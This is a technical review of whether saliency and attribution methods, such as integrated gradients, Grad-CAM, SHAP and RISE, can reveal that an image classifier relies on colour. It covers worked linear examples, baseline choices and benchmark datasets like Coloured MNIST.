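# Testing whether saliency and explanation methods detect colour-dependent decisions in image classifiers

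## Colour-dependent decisions and the methods meant to explain them

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns a label to a picture. It learns from labelled examples, and any property that goes with the label in those examples, such as an object's shape, its colour or the background behind it, can become a cue for the decision, whether or not the classifier's makers intended it. An explanation method is a procedure that identifies what a trained classifier's prediction is based on. Most of the common methods produce a heatmap, or saliency map, which highlights the influential pixels in the input. Researchers test whether these methods can reveal a reliance on colour by applying them to classifiers whose decisive cue they already know.

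A classifier's decision is colour-dependent if the prediction changes when an object's colour changes and everything else stays the same. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, describe a small convolutional network (a neural network that slides learned filters across the image) trained on ColorMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each class has its own colour. The network labelled every training digit correctly, but its accuracy was 23% on test digits whose colours no longer matched their classes. Guessing among ten digits yields 10%, so the network had learned a little about shape but relied mostly on colour. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, inverted the colours of the test digits in a similar experiment and measured an accuracy of 0.2%. This is far below guessing, which means that colour led the network to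 a wrong digit almost every time.

These low scores appeared only because the experimenters had altered the colours. Developers normally measure accuracy on images held back from the same collection, which share the regularities of the training set. Stammer and colleagues tested the effect of removing such regularities on CLEVR-Hans3, a set of rendered scenes with cubes, spheres and cylinders. Scenes of the first class contain a large cube and a large cylinder, and in the training and validation images the cube is always grey. In the second class, a small sphere is always metal in those images. A standard network reached 99.55% accuracy on the validation images and 70.34% on test images without these regularities, and the grey cube seems to have caused most of the drop. Grey is a spurious cue because it predicts the label in the training data but has no connection with the task.

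More training on the same images would not help. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018) represent the digits as points on a chart with shape on one axis and colour on the other. If each shape always comes in its own colour, a boundary based on either shape or colour alone separates the training digits perfectly, so the training data give no reason to prefer one over the other. Kim and colleagues expect the network to use colour because it is easier to extract.

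### Colour in an image, and scores for classes

A classifier receives a colour image as an array with a height, a width and three channels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue (RGB) value, commonly from 0 to 255. Full red and full green with no blue looks yellow. None of the three values alone is the colour in the everyday sense, because a change in lighting shifts them all together. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, found a correlation of 0.954 between the red and green values of one photograph.

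HSV, another way to describe colour, separates three properties that RGB mixes together. Hue is the kind of colour (red, orange, blue), saturation is its vividness, and value is its brightness. Birchfield drew an orange disk under light that fades from one side to the other. A threshold on hue recovered the whole disk, while a fixed range of RGB values missed the darkened side.

To turn a colour picture grey, software commonly computes a weighted sum,

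$$Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B,$$

with the largest weight on green because the eye is most sensitive to it. Pure green becomes a grey level of 150 and pure blue one of 29, where a plain average would give 85 for both. A grey copy therefore discards hue but can preserve a difference between two colours as a difference in brightness. Kim and colleagues ran into this with photographs of pets. They trained networks only on bright dogs and dark cats, or the reverse, and described the bias as one of colour. Networks trained on grey copies still showed it, probably because the bias lay in brightness all along.

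An image has no separate channel for shape. Rieger and colleagues point out that, in images of coloured digits, a single pixel carries only colour, and shape exists only in groups of pixels.

From the array $x$ the network computes a score $S_c(x)$ for every class $c$, and its prediction is the class with the highest score. A last step, the softmax, converts scores into probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}.$$

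Many explanation methods work with a class's raw score rather than its probability. The probability can also rise because the other classes' scores fall, so *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the score instead of the probability to generate images typical of a class.

### Methods that score pixels

Feature attribution methods give each input value, or each pixel, a score for its influence on the prediction. A heatmap displays these scores, usually one per pixel.

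The simplest is the input gradient. In a linear classifier, $S_c = w^T x + b$, the size of each weight shows how much the corresponding input value matters. A deep network is not linear, but in the immediate neighbourhood of an image $x_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score. Simonyan and colleagues compute these derivatives in one backward pass through the network (backpropagation, which also drives training). For a colour image they keep the largest absolute derivative among the three channels $k$ at each pixel:

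$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}, \qquad M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ijk}|.$$

A high value marks a pixel where a tiny change would alter the score strongly.

Gradient maps tend to look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggest a reason: the derivatives for the red, green and blue values of a single pixel can swing sharply between two images that look identical to a person. Their method, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image $n$ times and averages the resulting maps,

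$$M^{\mathrm{smooth}}_c(x) = \frac{M_c(x + \epsilon_1) + \dots + M_c(x + \epsilon_n)}{n},$$

where each $\epsilon_i$ is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise. Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye and liked noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the image's value range, with little visible gain beyond 50 copies. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the price of the cleaner picture is a slightly less precise account of the network's behaviour at the image itself. The same averaging works on top of other gradient methods.

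Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced guided backpropagation, which alters the backward pass. Many networks contain rectifiers (ReLUs), functions that keep positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. The ordinary gradient passes back through a rectifier wherever its input $x_l$ was positive. Guided backpropagation also requires the returning signal $R_{l+1}$ to be positive:

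$$R_l = R_{l+1} \cdot \mathbf{1}[x_l > 0] \cdot \mathbf{1}[R_{l+1} > 0],$$

where each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the account of *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), this joins the ordinary gradient to an older method, Deconvnet, which checks only the returning signal. The output is often much sharper than a gradient map, but it is no longer the derivative of the class score.

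All of these methods look at the network close to one image, and a cue can matter a great deal without leaving a trace there. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a network with one input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although moving $x$ from 0 to 2 produced the entire output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the image with a baseline $x'$, a reference image that stands for "no information" and is usually black. The method adds up the gradients along the straight line from baseline to image:

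$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In the one-input example, the slope is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so the attribution is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, the full change in output. In general, the attributions of all inputs sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. They advise choosing a baseline that the network scores near zero, so that the sum accounts for the prediction itself. They approximate the integral with 20 to 300 gradient computations. Because of the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$, an input equal to the baseline receives an attribution of zero whatever the network does with it. Smilkov and colleagues describe the equivalent problem for maps that multiply gradients by pixel values. If black is stored as 0, such a map never highlights a black ball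 on a white background, even when the classifier recognises the ball correctly.

Grad-CAM leaves the pixels aside and works on feature maps, the grids of activations that a convolutional layer puts out. As Birchfield sets out the steps, the method takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each feature map $A^k$ and averages it over all $Z$ positions to obtain one weight per map. It then adds the weighted maps together and keeps only the positive part:

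$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

The result has the coarse resolution of the chosen layer, usually the last convolutional one, and software enlarges it to lie over the image.

Masking methods need no access to the network's interior. They hide parts of the image, run the classifier on the altered copies and work out from the scores which parts mattered. LIME divides the image into superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and hides random selections of them. It then fits a linear model to the classifier's scores,

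$$g(z) = w_0 + \sum_j w_j z_j,$$

in which $z_j$ is 1 if patch $j$ is visible and 0 if it is hidden; copies closer to the original count for more in the fit. The weight $w_j$ is the patch's attribution. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, object that the patches may not match the regions that matter, and that a linear model may misrepresent a sufficiently complex network.

SHAP borrows a rule for sharing costs from economics, the Shapley value. Starting from the baseline, it switches the $n$ features to their actual values one at a time and records how much the output changes when feature $i$ has its turn. The attribution is the average of that change over all possible orders $\pi$:

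$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[f(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - f(P_i^{\pi})\big],$$

where $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of features that come before $i$. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features and an astronomical number of orders, so practical versions sample a few orders or group pixels into patches. Shapley values satisfy completeness too, yet they can disagree with integrated gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues take the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of zero and the input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$. Integrated gradients assign the whole output to $x_1$, and the Shapley rule gives each input one half. They concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. Desirable mathematical properties thus do not single out one correct heatmap.

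RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, multiplies the image $I$ by $N$ random masks $M_i$ and scores each pixel $\lambda$ by the classifier's average output when that pixel was visible:

$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\, N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda).$$

RISE masks begin as small random grids of zeros and ones. They are enlarged smoothly and shifted at random to avoid sharp edges, which could themselves disturb the classifier. Masking methods also depend on a baseline, because a hidden pixel must have some colour, which in RISE is black.

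### Explanations in other forms

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) starts from a concept that the user supplies as example images, such as pictures of red surfaces. The method records one layer's activations for these pictures and for random ones, and fits a linear classifier that separates the two groups. The vector $v$ perpendicular to the classifier's boundary points towards "more red" within that layer. If $a(x)$ denotes the layer's activations for image $x$ and $S_c$ the score of class $c$, the product $\nabla_a S_c(a(x)) \cdot v$ is positive when a small step towards red raises that score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which the product is positive. This score describes the class as a whole, and the method covers only concepts that the user thought to test.

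Other methods rank the training images by their influence on a prediction. One way is to estimate how the network's loss $L$ (its training error) on a test image $x$ would change if training gave slightly more weight to an image $z$:

$$-\nabla_\theta L(x)^T H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The user looks at the top of the ranking and has to notice what those images have in common, which might be their colour.

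A counterfactual image is an altered copy $x^*$ of the input that receives a different label, with the alteration kept as small as possible:

$$x^* = \arg\min_{u} d(x, u) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{class}(u) \neq \mathrm{class}(x),$$

for some measure of distance $d$. Often a second network generates the copy, so that it still looks like a photograph. If the only visible difference between a red car and its counterfactual is blue paint, the pair points to colour directly.

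### Faithfulness, ground truth and two separate questions

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the classifier computes. The usual definition for heatmaps is narrower. For example, *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of mammogram classifiers, defines a faithful map as one that marks the pixels the classifier uses. A map can look tidy and sensible without being faithful. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that the scattered pixels in a gradient map could be noise or could be exactly the pixels the network relies on.

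Comparing heatmaps with human judgement does not settle whether they show what the classifier used. Many evaluations check whether a heatmap falls inside a box that a person drew around the object. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises a car by the road beneath it. A heatmap that correctly highlights the road would score badly against a box around the car. When a heatmap looks wrong, either the classifier or the explanation may be at fault, and Sundararajan and colleagues found no empirical evaluation that could distinguish the two.

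Experimenters avoid this problem by building the test so that they know which cue or set of pixels the classifier uses. That known cue or set of pixels is called the ground truth. They also have to confirm that the trained classifier depends on the cue, since a network may not use a cue planted in its training images.

Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, observe that researchers have never agreed on what saliency maps are for. They sort the questions a user might ask by the comparison the user has in mind ("Why husky?" or "Why husky and not shih-tzu?") and by the breadth of the class (husky or dog). Tests on colour need a further division, because the ground truth includes both the location of the decisive pixels and the property that made them decisive. Showing the location is localisation, and showing the property is identification.

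A heatmap can show why a network gave its answer when the misleading cue occupies its own part of the image. In Decoy-MNIST, another altered digit set, the cue is a grey patch in a corner, so a heatmap that highlights the corner largely identifies the cue. Ink colour, however, covers the same pixels as the digit. Stammer and colleagues show a zero that their network, trained on coloured digits, classified as a nine because it had the ink colour of the training nines. The Grad-CAM map highlights the zero, but a viewer who did not know how the training digits were coloured could not tell from the map why the network answered "nine".

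Photographs raise the same difficulty. Petsiuk and colleagues present a picture of several sheep in which a widely used network also detects a cow. Their heatmap for "cow" highlights the one black sheep, and they suggest that the training images contained few black sheep. This is plausible, but people looking at the map inferred that colour was to blame. The map could look the same if the sheep's outline or pose had misled the network.

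## Why a heatmap can miss a decision based on colour

Two classifiers simple enough to work out by hand show how a decision based on colour and one based on shape can produce the same heatmap.

Let each channel value run from 0 to 1, so that pure red is (1, 0, 0). The image has 100 pixels. Ten of them form a pure red object and the other 90 are black. A colour classifier scores the image by adding up red minus green over all pixels $p$:

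$$F_{\text{colour}} = \sum_p (R_p - G_p).$$

The score is 10, and it would still be 10 if the red pixels lay scattered across the image. A shape classifier reads only luminance, the weighted sum that produces a grey copy, and compares it with a template $t$:

$$F_{\text{shape}} = \sum_p t_p\,(0.299R_p + 0.587G_p + 0.114B_p).$$

The template is 1 at the ten pixels where the shape should be and −1 everywhere else. The red object covers exactly those ten pixels and scores 2.99. A grey object of the same luminance in the same place would get the same score.

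### Two rules, one heatmap

Both classifiers are linear, so their gradients equal their weights and do not depend on the image. For the colour classifier, the derivatives with respect to red, green and blue are (1, −1, 0) at every pixel, including the black background. A map of the largest absolute derivative at each pixel is therefore flat. This is correct, because adding a little red would raise the score by the same amount at any pixel. SmoothGrad produces the same map because it averages identical gradients. The shape classifier's derivatives are (0.299, 0.587, 0.114) inside the template and the negatives of these values outside it. Its map of absolute values is also flat, so the template is visible only if the map shows the sign.

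Multiplying each derivative by the pixel's own value makes the object appear in the heatmap. Sundararajan and colleagues call this product a reasonable starting point for attribution, because people who debug linear models routinely look at each coefficient times its feature value. Under the colour classifier, a red pixel receives (1, 0, 0) and a black pixel receives zero. Integrated gradients with a black baseline give the same values, because the gradient is constant along the path from black to the image. Under the shape classifier, a red pixel receives (0.299, 0, 0) and a black pixel again receives zero, so both classifiers' heatmaps mark only the object.

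The two maps still differ by a factor of 0.299, but a viewer would rarely see the difference. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (Tětková, Dreier and colleagues, 2024) points out that when software scales each map separately, the highest value always gets the same shade, however much the magnitudes differ. Nor could a viewer identify the cue from the factor, since multiplying the shape classifier's score by a constant would remove the factor without changing which cue the classifier uses.

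Displaying the three channels separately does not help in this example, because both classifiers' attributions lie entirely in the red channel. The shape classifier's formula gives green the largest weight, but the object contains no green for that weight to multiply. With a black baseline, strong attribution in the red channel may therefore reflect the object's colour rather than the classifier's rule.

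In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) tested heatmaps for a trained network that answers questions about rendered scenes, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. They computed the share of each heatmap's total that fell on the object in question. With integrated gradients, the average share was 0.70 for questions about colour and 0.71 for all questions about a single object, which also cover shape, size and material. With layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score back through the network and divides it among the units of each layer by their contributions, the averages were 0.87 and 0.85. The share on the object was thus about the same whatever property the network had to report. These scores measure only how much of the attribution falls on the object, so they would not detect a difference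 within it.

### The baseline as a choice of colour

Sundararajan and colleagues want a baseline to represent a complete absence of signal. For an object recognition network, they take a black image to mean the absence of objects. They think an image of random noise would also work, though black may give cleaner pictures of edges. This comparison is sensible for a user who wants to know which object mattered, but poor for one who suspects that the decision depends on colour, because removing the object removes both its colour and its shape.

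If the baseline is instead a plain red image, the object's pixels equal the baseline, so they receive zero attribution under both classifiers. Under the colour classifier, each of the 90 black pixels receives −1, because going from red to black lowers the score. A heatmap of absolute values would show a bright background around a dark object.

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, describe integrated gradients as blind to pixels that match the baseline's colour. With a black baseline, their heatmap of a killer whale leaves out the black parts of the animal. The advice to pick a baseline that scores near zero rules out the red image for the colour classifier, which scores it 100, but doesn't rule out a black image.

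A greyscale copy of the image is a more useful baseline for colour. Each red pixel has a luminance of 0.299, so its grey counterpart is (0.299, 0.299, 0.299), and the difference is (0.701, −0.299, −0.299). Multiplying this difference by the colour classifier's weights gives 0.701 from red and 0.299 from green, which add up to 1 per pixel and 10 for the ten-pixel object. The shape classifier's three terms sum to zero. The table lists the red, green and blue attributions for one object pixel, in that order, and the total over all ten pixels.

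| Baseline | Colour classifier, one pixel | Object total | Shape classifier, one pixel | Object total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | (1, 0, 0) | 10 | (0.299, 0, 0) | 2.99 |
| Red | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Greyscale copy | (0.701, 0.299, 0) | 10 | (0.210, −0.176, −0.034) | 0 |

Completeness explains the last row. With a greyscale copy as the baseline, the attributions must add up to the effect on the score of removing colour while keeping luminance. The colour classifier gives the grey copy a score of 0, while the shape classifier gives it 2.99, the same score it gives the original image.

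The greyscale baseline also works when a classifier adds the two cues together. Integrated gradients are linear, so the attributions for $aF_{\text{colour}} + bF_{\text{shape}}$ are the same weighted sum of the separate attributions. With a black baseline, each object pixel receives $a + 0.299b$, which is not enough to determine $a$. With the greyscale baseline, the total attribution is $10a$, whatever $b$ is.

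### Limits of the greyscale baseline

A user can measure the total effect of removing colour without an attribution method, by running the classifier on the image and on its grey copy and subtracting one score from the other. Integrated gradients only divide that difference among pixels, which is useful when a scene contains several coloured objects.

A network's training data may also contain no grey photographs. Its score could then fall because the grey copy is unlike that data, and the total would include that fall. Sturmfels and colleagues discuss the same objection to tests that delete pixels, and add that the intermediate images used by integrated gradients generally lie outside the training data as well. With a grey copy as the baseline, the intermediate images are less saturated versions of the photograph at the same luminance. They seem a milder departure from the training data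 than a photograph emerging from black, but they could still affect the network's score.

Repainting the object in another colour from the training set avoids the grey image but tests only one pair of colours. A difference in brightness can also change the result. If the baseline shows the object in pure green, the shape classifier's total is −2.88, because pure green has a higher luminance than pure red. With a darker green (value 0.509) that has the same luminance as the red, the total returns to about zero.

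Even with a grey copy, the total is exactly zero only because the shape classifier uses the same luminance formula as the conversion to grey. A classifier that applied the template to the plain average of the three channels would compute 0.333 at each object pixel in the original and 0.299 in the copy. Its total would be 0.34, a small value that would wrongly suggest it uses colour. A trained network won't necessarily follow either formula.

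A heatmap that uses a greyscale copy of the image as its baseline can miss a decision based on grey. In CLEVR-Hans3, a set of rendered scenes by Stammer and colleagues, the misleading cue is the grey of the large cube. Converting the image to greyscale does not change a neutral grey cube, so the cube's pixels receive zero attribution even if the network depends on their being grey.

Cues can also interact. Suppose the score were the product of the two classifiers' scores, 10 × 2.99 = 29.9. The grey copy would score 0, and the whole 29.9 would count as an effect of colour, although losing the shape could also reduce the score to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between input features. Removing colour can also change a score without changing the prediction, so establishing a colour-dependent decision requires checking whether the class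 with the highest score changes too.

### Other baselines

Sturmfels and colleagues looked for baselines without a blind colour, and their candidates give quite different results when colour is the cue. One is the image furthest from the original within the valid range of values. For the red object, this is cyan, (0, 1, 1), on white. Each object pixel then gets an attribution of 2 for the colour classifier, twice as much as with a black baseline, because red is now compared with its opposite. They object that such a baseline contains a lot of information about the original and so does not represent missing information.

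A blurred copy of the image is a more intuitive baseline, but it works worse for colour. Blurring spreads the red without removing it, so the colour classifier still scores the copy 10, provided that no red spreads past the edge of the image. The attributions then sum to zero, with positive values inside the object's border and negative ones outside. In a large, evenly coloured object, the interior would receive almost no attribution, so the heatmap would trace the outline. A viewer might well conclude that the classifier relied on shape, although it used only colour. Sturmfels and colleagues warn more generally that a blurred baseline favours fine detail over pixels that resemble their neighbours.

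Random noise can match a pixel's colour by chance, which is a reason to average over many random baselines. The same averaging works with real images. A method called expected gradients draws baselines $x'$ from the training data $D$ and points $\alpha$ at random along each path:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

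For a linear classifier, expected gradients give the same result as integrated gradients with the average training image as the baseline. If four in five training images were pure red at some pixel and the rest were black, the pixel's average red value would be 0.8, and a red pixel there would receive an attribution of only 0.2 from the colour classifier. The attributions therefore measure how far the image departs from the training average. Expected gradients also need more samples than integrated gradients to reach a stable result. Sturmfels and colleagues compared all these baselines and did not name a best one.

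Gradient times input has no explicit baseline, but the colour stored as zero acts as one, so Arras and colleagues expect its heatmaps to be very sensitive to preprocessing. In their scenes, which have a grey background, integrated gradients also worked far better with a baseline of average colour than with a black one. With the black baseline, the share of attribution on the right object was only 0.27.

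### Three channel scores in one pixel

A heatmap normally has one value per pixel, while most gradient methods produce three. Tětková and colleagues compare four ways of combining the attributions $a_R$, $a_G$ and $a_B$. They are the mean (which is the sum divided by three), the maximum, the largest absolute value and a root mean square,

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}\left(a_R^2 + a_G^2 + a_B^2\right)}.$$

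The choice of how to combine the colour channels into one value per pixel can erase evidence of colour or create it. The colour classifier's raw gradient is (1, −1, 0) at every pixel. This sums to zero over the channels, so a classifier that uses only colour gets a blank map. The largest absolute value is 1, but taking it discards the sign, so a classifier that added up green minus red would get the same map. The ordinary maximum is also 1 for both classifiers.

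With the greyscale baseline, the sum is the right choice and the alternatives are misleading. The shape classifier's attributions at an object pixel, (0.210, −0.176, −0.034), correctly add up to zero, but their maximum and their largest absolute value are both 0.210. After scaling, a heatmap of either value would show a bright object on a dark background, exactly as it would for the colour classifier.

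Tjoa and Guan (2020), in *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, encountered this problem with trained networks. They drew artificial cells in ten classes, three of which are rectangles that differ only in the main colour of their border. For a mainly red border, roughly (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the plain gradient method gave positive values in all three channels. These signs may have little to do with the network, because the method is usually defined to take absolute values. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by one from guided backpropagation, gave negative values in green and blue. Tjoa and Guan consider this consistent with reading negative values as evidence against the class. But their scoring procedure summed the channels, so positive and negative values cancelled. They call this cancellation "questionable" and suspect that it lowered guided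 Grad-CAM's scores.

This is weak evidence that channel signs can carry information about colour, because it comes from looking at example heatmaps. The study's numerical scores all use the summed channels. Other methods responded to colour erratically, and Tjoa and Guan found it difficult to recommend any of them strongly for detecting colour.

Researchers have no agreed way to combine the channels. Arras and colleagues tried ten and reported the best result for each explanation method, because they cared about where the attributions were and not about their colour values. Tětková and colleagues tested four options on a real task in which colour matters, recognising barley kernels with pink fusarium, a fungal infection that leaves pink markings. No option was best for every method. The choice affected how well raw gradients and guided backpropagation agreed with hand-drawn annotations, but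 it made little difference for one version of LRP. They advise users to decide first what the combined value should mean, and then to look for a method that performs well with it.

### A correct map of a misread digit

Some methods never produce separate scores for each colour channel. LIME and RISE hide a pixel's red, green and blue values together, and Grad-CAM starts from feature maps deep inside the network. Grad-CAM also loses the distinction between colour and shape when it adds the weighted feature maps together. For example, one feature map $A^1$ might respond to a certain ink colour and another, $A^2$, to round outlines, with both active over the same digit. A network that classifies by colour would have weights $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$, and one that classifies by shape would have the reverse. Both heatmaps would show a bright patch over the digit. A user could tell the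 networks apart by their weights only if they already knew what each feature map responds to.

Stammer and colleagues give an example from a network trained on coloured digits. When the network mistook a zero for a nine because of its colour, the Grad-CAM map highlighted the digit but did not show that colour was the reason. Stammer and colleagues compare such explanations to a child who points at something but cannot say why it matters.

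A defender of heatmaps can reply that this map is correct, because the decisive pixels are those of the digit and Grad-CAM was designed only to show their location. On this view, the viewer is wrong to expect the map to show which property of those pixels, such as colour, led to the decision.

The reply is fair to the method, but it limits what anyone can conclude from the map. A heatmap that highlights the digit is evidence that the network is not relying on a cue in the background or in a corner. The network could still be relying on any property of the digit, including its colour, so the map does not show that it recognises digits by their form. Viewers may overlook this. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), a user study, found that participants mentioned colour more often when they saw no heatmaps.

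The gap also matters for repairing a network. One technique retrains the network with a penalty for attributions that fall on pixels a person has marked as irrelevant. This works for a grey patch in the corner of an image. With coloured digits, the person would have to mark the digit itself, which contains the pixels the network should use. Stammer and colleagues considered penalising the colour channels instead, but judged this no easier than using counterexamples to remove the bias from the training data.

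## Building image sets in which colour or shape gives the answer

Experimenters begin by controlling a classifier's training images so that they know which cue it uses. They need one set in which colour but not shape predicts the label, and a matching set in which the reverse is true. An explanation method that can identify colour should give different results for classifiers trained on the two sets.

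The same images can be used for both sets, with only the labels changed. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) describes a set of images $X_{ij}$ that includes every combination of colour $i$ and shape $j$, each numbered from 1 to $L$. The task is to recognise colour if the label is $i$ and shape if it is $j$. Because the images are identical, they cannot cause a consistent difference between the explanations for classifiers trained on these two tasks. Keeping only the images with $i = j$ produces a "diagonal" set, in which colour and shape both predict the label perfectly, so the network may learn either.

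### Choices in the design

Colour can predict the label in all training images or only in some. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, varied how often the cue matched the label, using texture rather than colour. They gave handwritten digits class-specific textures, converted the images into features with ten fixed methods, most of them pretrained networks, and fitted a simple classifier to each set of features. When the texture matched the label in 75% of training images, the classifiers correctly identified 38% of test digits that carried another class's texture. When it always matched, they correctly identified 0.5% and assigned 97.5% to the texture's class. Less reliable textures were enough to mislead networks that learned their own features from small photographs. Their accuracy on images with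 another class's texture was 31% after training with an uninformative texture and 9% after training with a 75% match.

If colour behaves like texture here, a cue that always predicts the label provides the most reliable ground truth. A cue that only partly predicts the label is closer to ordinary data, but the classifier may then combine colour and shape in unknown proportions.

The colour can be on the object, the background or both, as in the digits of *Predicting with High Correlation Features* (2019). *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models* (Chaibub Neto, 2020) gives a hypothetical example with photographs of cows on green pasture and camels in beige desert. A heatmap can reveal that a classifier relies on background colour by highlighting the background. Colour on the object is a harder test because the explanation method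 must identify colour as the feature used, not just highlight the object.

If the classes use a few fixed colours, an experimenter can repaint an object in another class's colour and know in advance which answer a colour-based classifier should give. If hue varies continuously, the experimenter can change it in small steps until the prediction flips, but the hues of neighbouring classes may overlap.

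Synthetic shapes give exact control and exact outlines, but results on them may not carry over to photographs. Altering photographs requires an outline of each object, and the result can look odd. *Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021) makes this complaint about a set that pastes objects onto unrelated scenes, such as a dog in a bamboo forest. Photographs can instead be sorted. Kim and colleagues went through 25,000 pictures of pets by hand and obtained 10,047 of bright dogs and dark cats and 6,738 of dark dogs and bright cats, leaving out ambiguous animals such as dalmatians. Sorting keeps the photographs natural, but bright and dark dogs may also differ in breed, and so in shape.

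### Coloured MNIST with two colours

The best-known such set is Coloured MNIST, a version of the MNIST handwritten digits. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) built it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* to test a training method meant to ignore unreliable cues. They put digits 0 to 4 in class 0 and 5 to 9 in class 1, then flipped 25% of these labels at random. They coloured images with a final label of 1 red and the others green, except for a fraction $p_e$ that received the opposite colour. This fraction was 0.2 and 0.1 in the two training sets and 0.9 in the test set.

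A classifier that looks only at colour and has learned that red means 1 is right in a share $1 - p_e$ of the images. This is 80% and 90% in the training sets and 10% in the test set. A colour classifier fitted to the test set itself would learn the reverse rule and reach 90%. A classifier that looks only at shape can at best recognise every digit, but it cannot foresee the flipped labels, so its limit is 75% in all three sets. Digit and colour point to different classes when exactly one of them matches the label:

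$$P(\text{disagree}) = 0.25\,(1 - p_e) + 0.75\,p_e.$$

| Set | Rule "red means 1" | Best colour-only rule for this set | Best shape-only rule | Digit and colour disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, $p_e = 0.2$ | 80% | 80% | 75% | 35% |
| Training, $p_e = 0.1$ | 90% | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Test, $p_e = 0.9$ | 10% | 90% | 75% | 70% |

Using both cues is no more accurate in training than using colour alone. Across the two training sets combined, colour is right in about 65% of the images where the cues disagree, so the best rule is to always follow colour, which gives 85% accuracy. Without the flipped labels, the digit would predict the label perfectly, and a network could do better by ignoring colour.

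An ordinarily trained network reached 87.4% accuracy on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set. Its training accuracy is above 85%, so it had probably memorised some of the flipped labels. Its test accuracy is above the 10% of a pure colour rule, so it also made some use of shape. Suppose it follows the digit in a share $q$ of the test images where colour and shape disagree, whether or not the label was flipped, and gives the shared answer where they agree. Its test accuracy is then $0.10 + 0.65q$, and 17.1% corresponds to a $q$ of about 0.11. A network trained on grey digits scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% in the test, close to the limit of 75%.

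This mixture is a drawback for testing explanation methods, but the same recipe can produce sets in which only colour or only shape predicts the label. Flipping half of the labels makes the digit useless, and setting $p_e = 0$ then makes colour predict the label perfectly. Flipping no labels and setting $p_e = 0.5$ gives the matching shape set, in which colour is useless. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) includes a related variant in which colour is the stable cue instead of the digit.

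The colours of the test set matter too. Wang, Buçinca and Ma (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Fair Representations*, trained on digits with $p_e = 0.2$ and coloured the test digits at random. The accuracy of their ordinary network fell from 81.7% to 58.3%. With random colours, a pure colour rule scores 50%, the same as guessing, so a low score could also mean that the network learned nothing. With the reversed colours used by Arjovsky and colleagues, a colour rule scores far below guessing, and a score that low is hard to explain in any other way. Chaibub Neto weakened the link between colour and label in five steps and found that unadjusted networks lost more accuracy with each step.

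### Ten colours and continuous hues

Other versions keep all ten digits as classes. Kim and colleagues chose a different mean colour for each digit and drew the colour of each training image from a normal distribution around its digit's mean. They used variances from 0.02 to 0.05. A smaller variance makes colour a more reliable cue, and with zero variance colour identifies the digit perfectly. *Null-sampling for Interpretable and Fair Representations* (2020) describes the same construction with mean colours spread as widely as possible.

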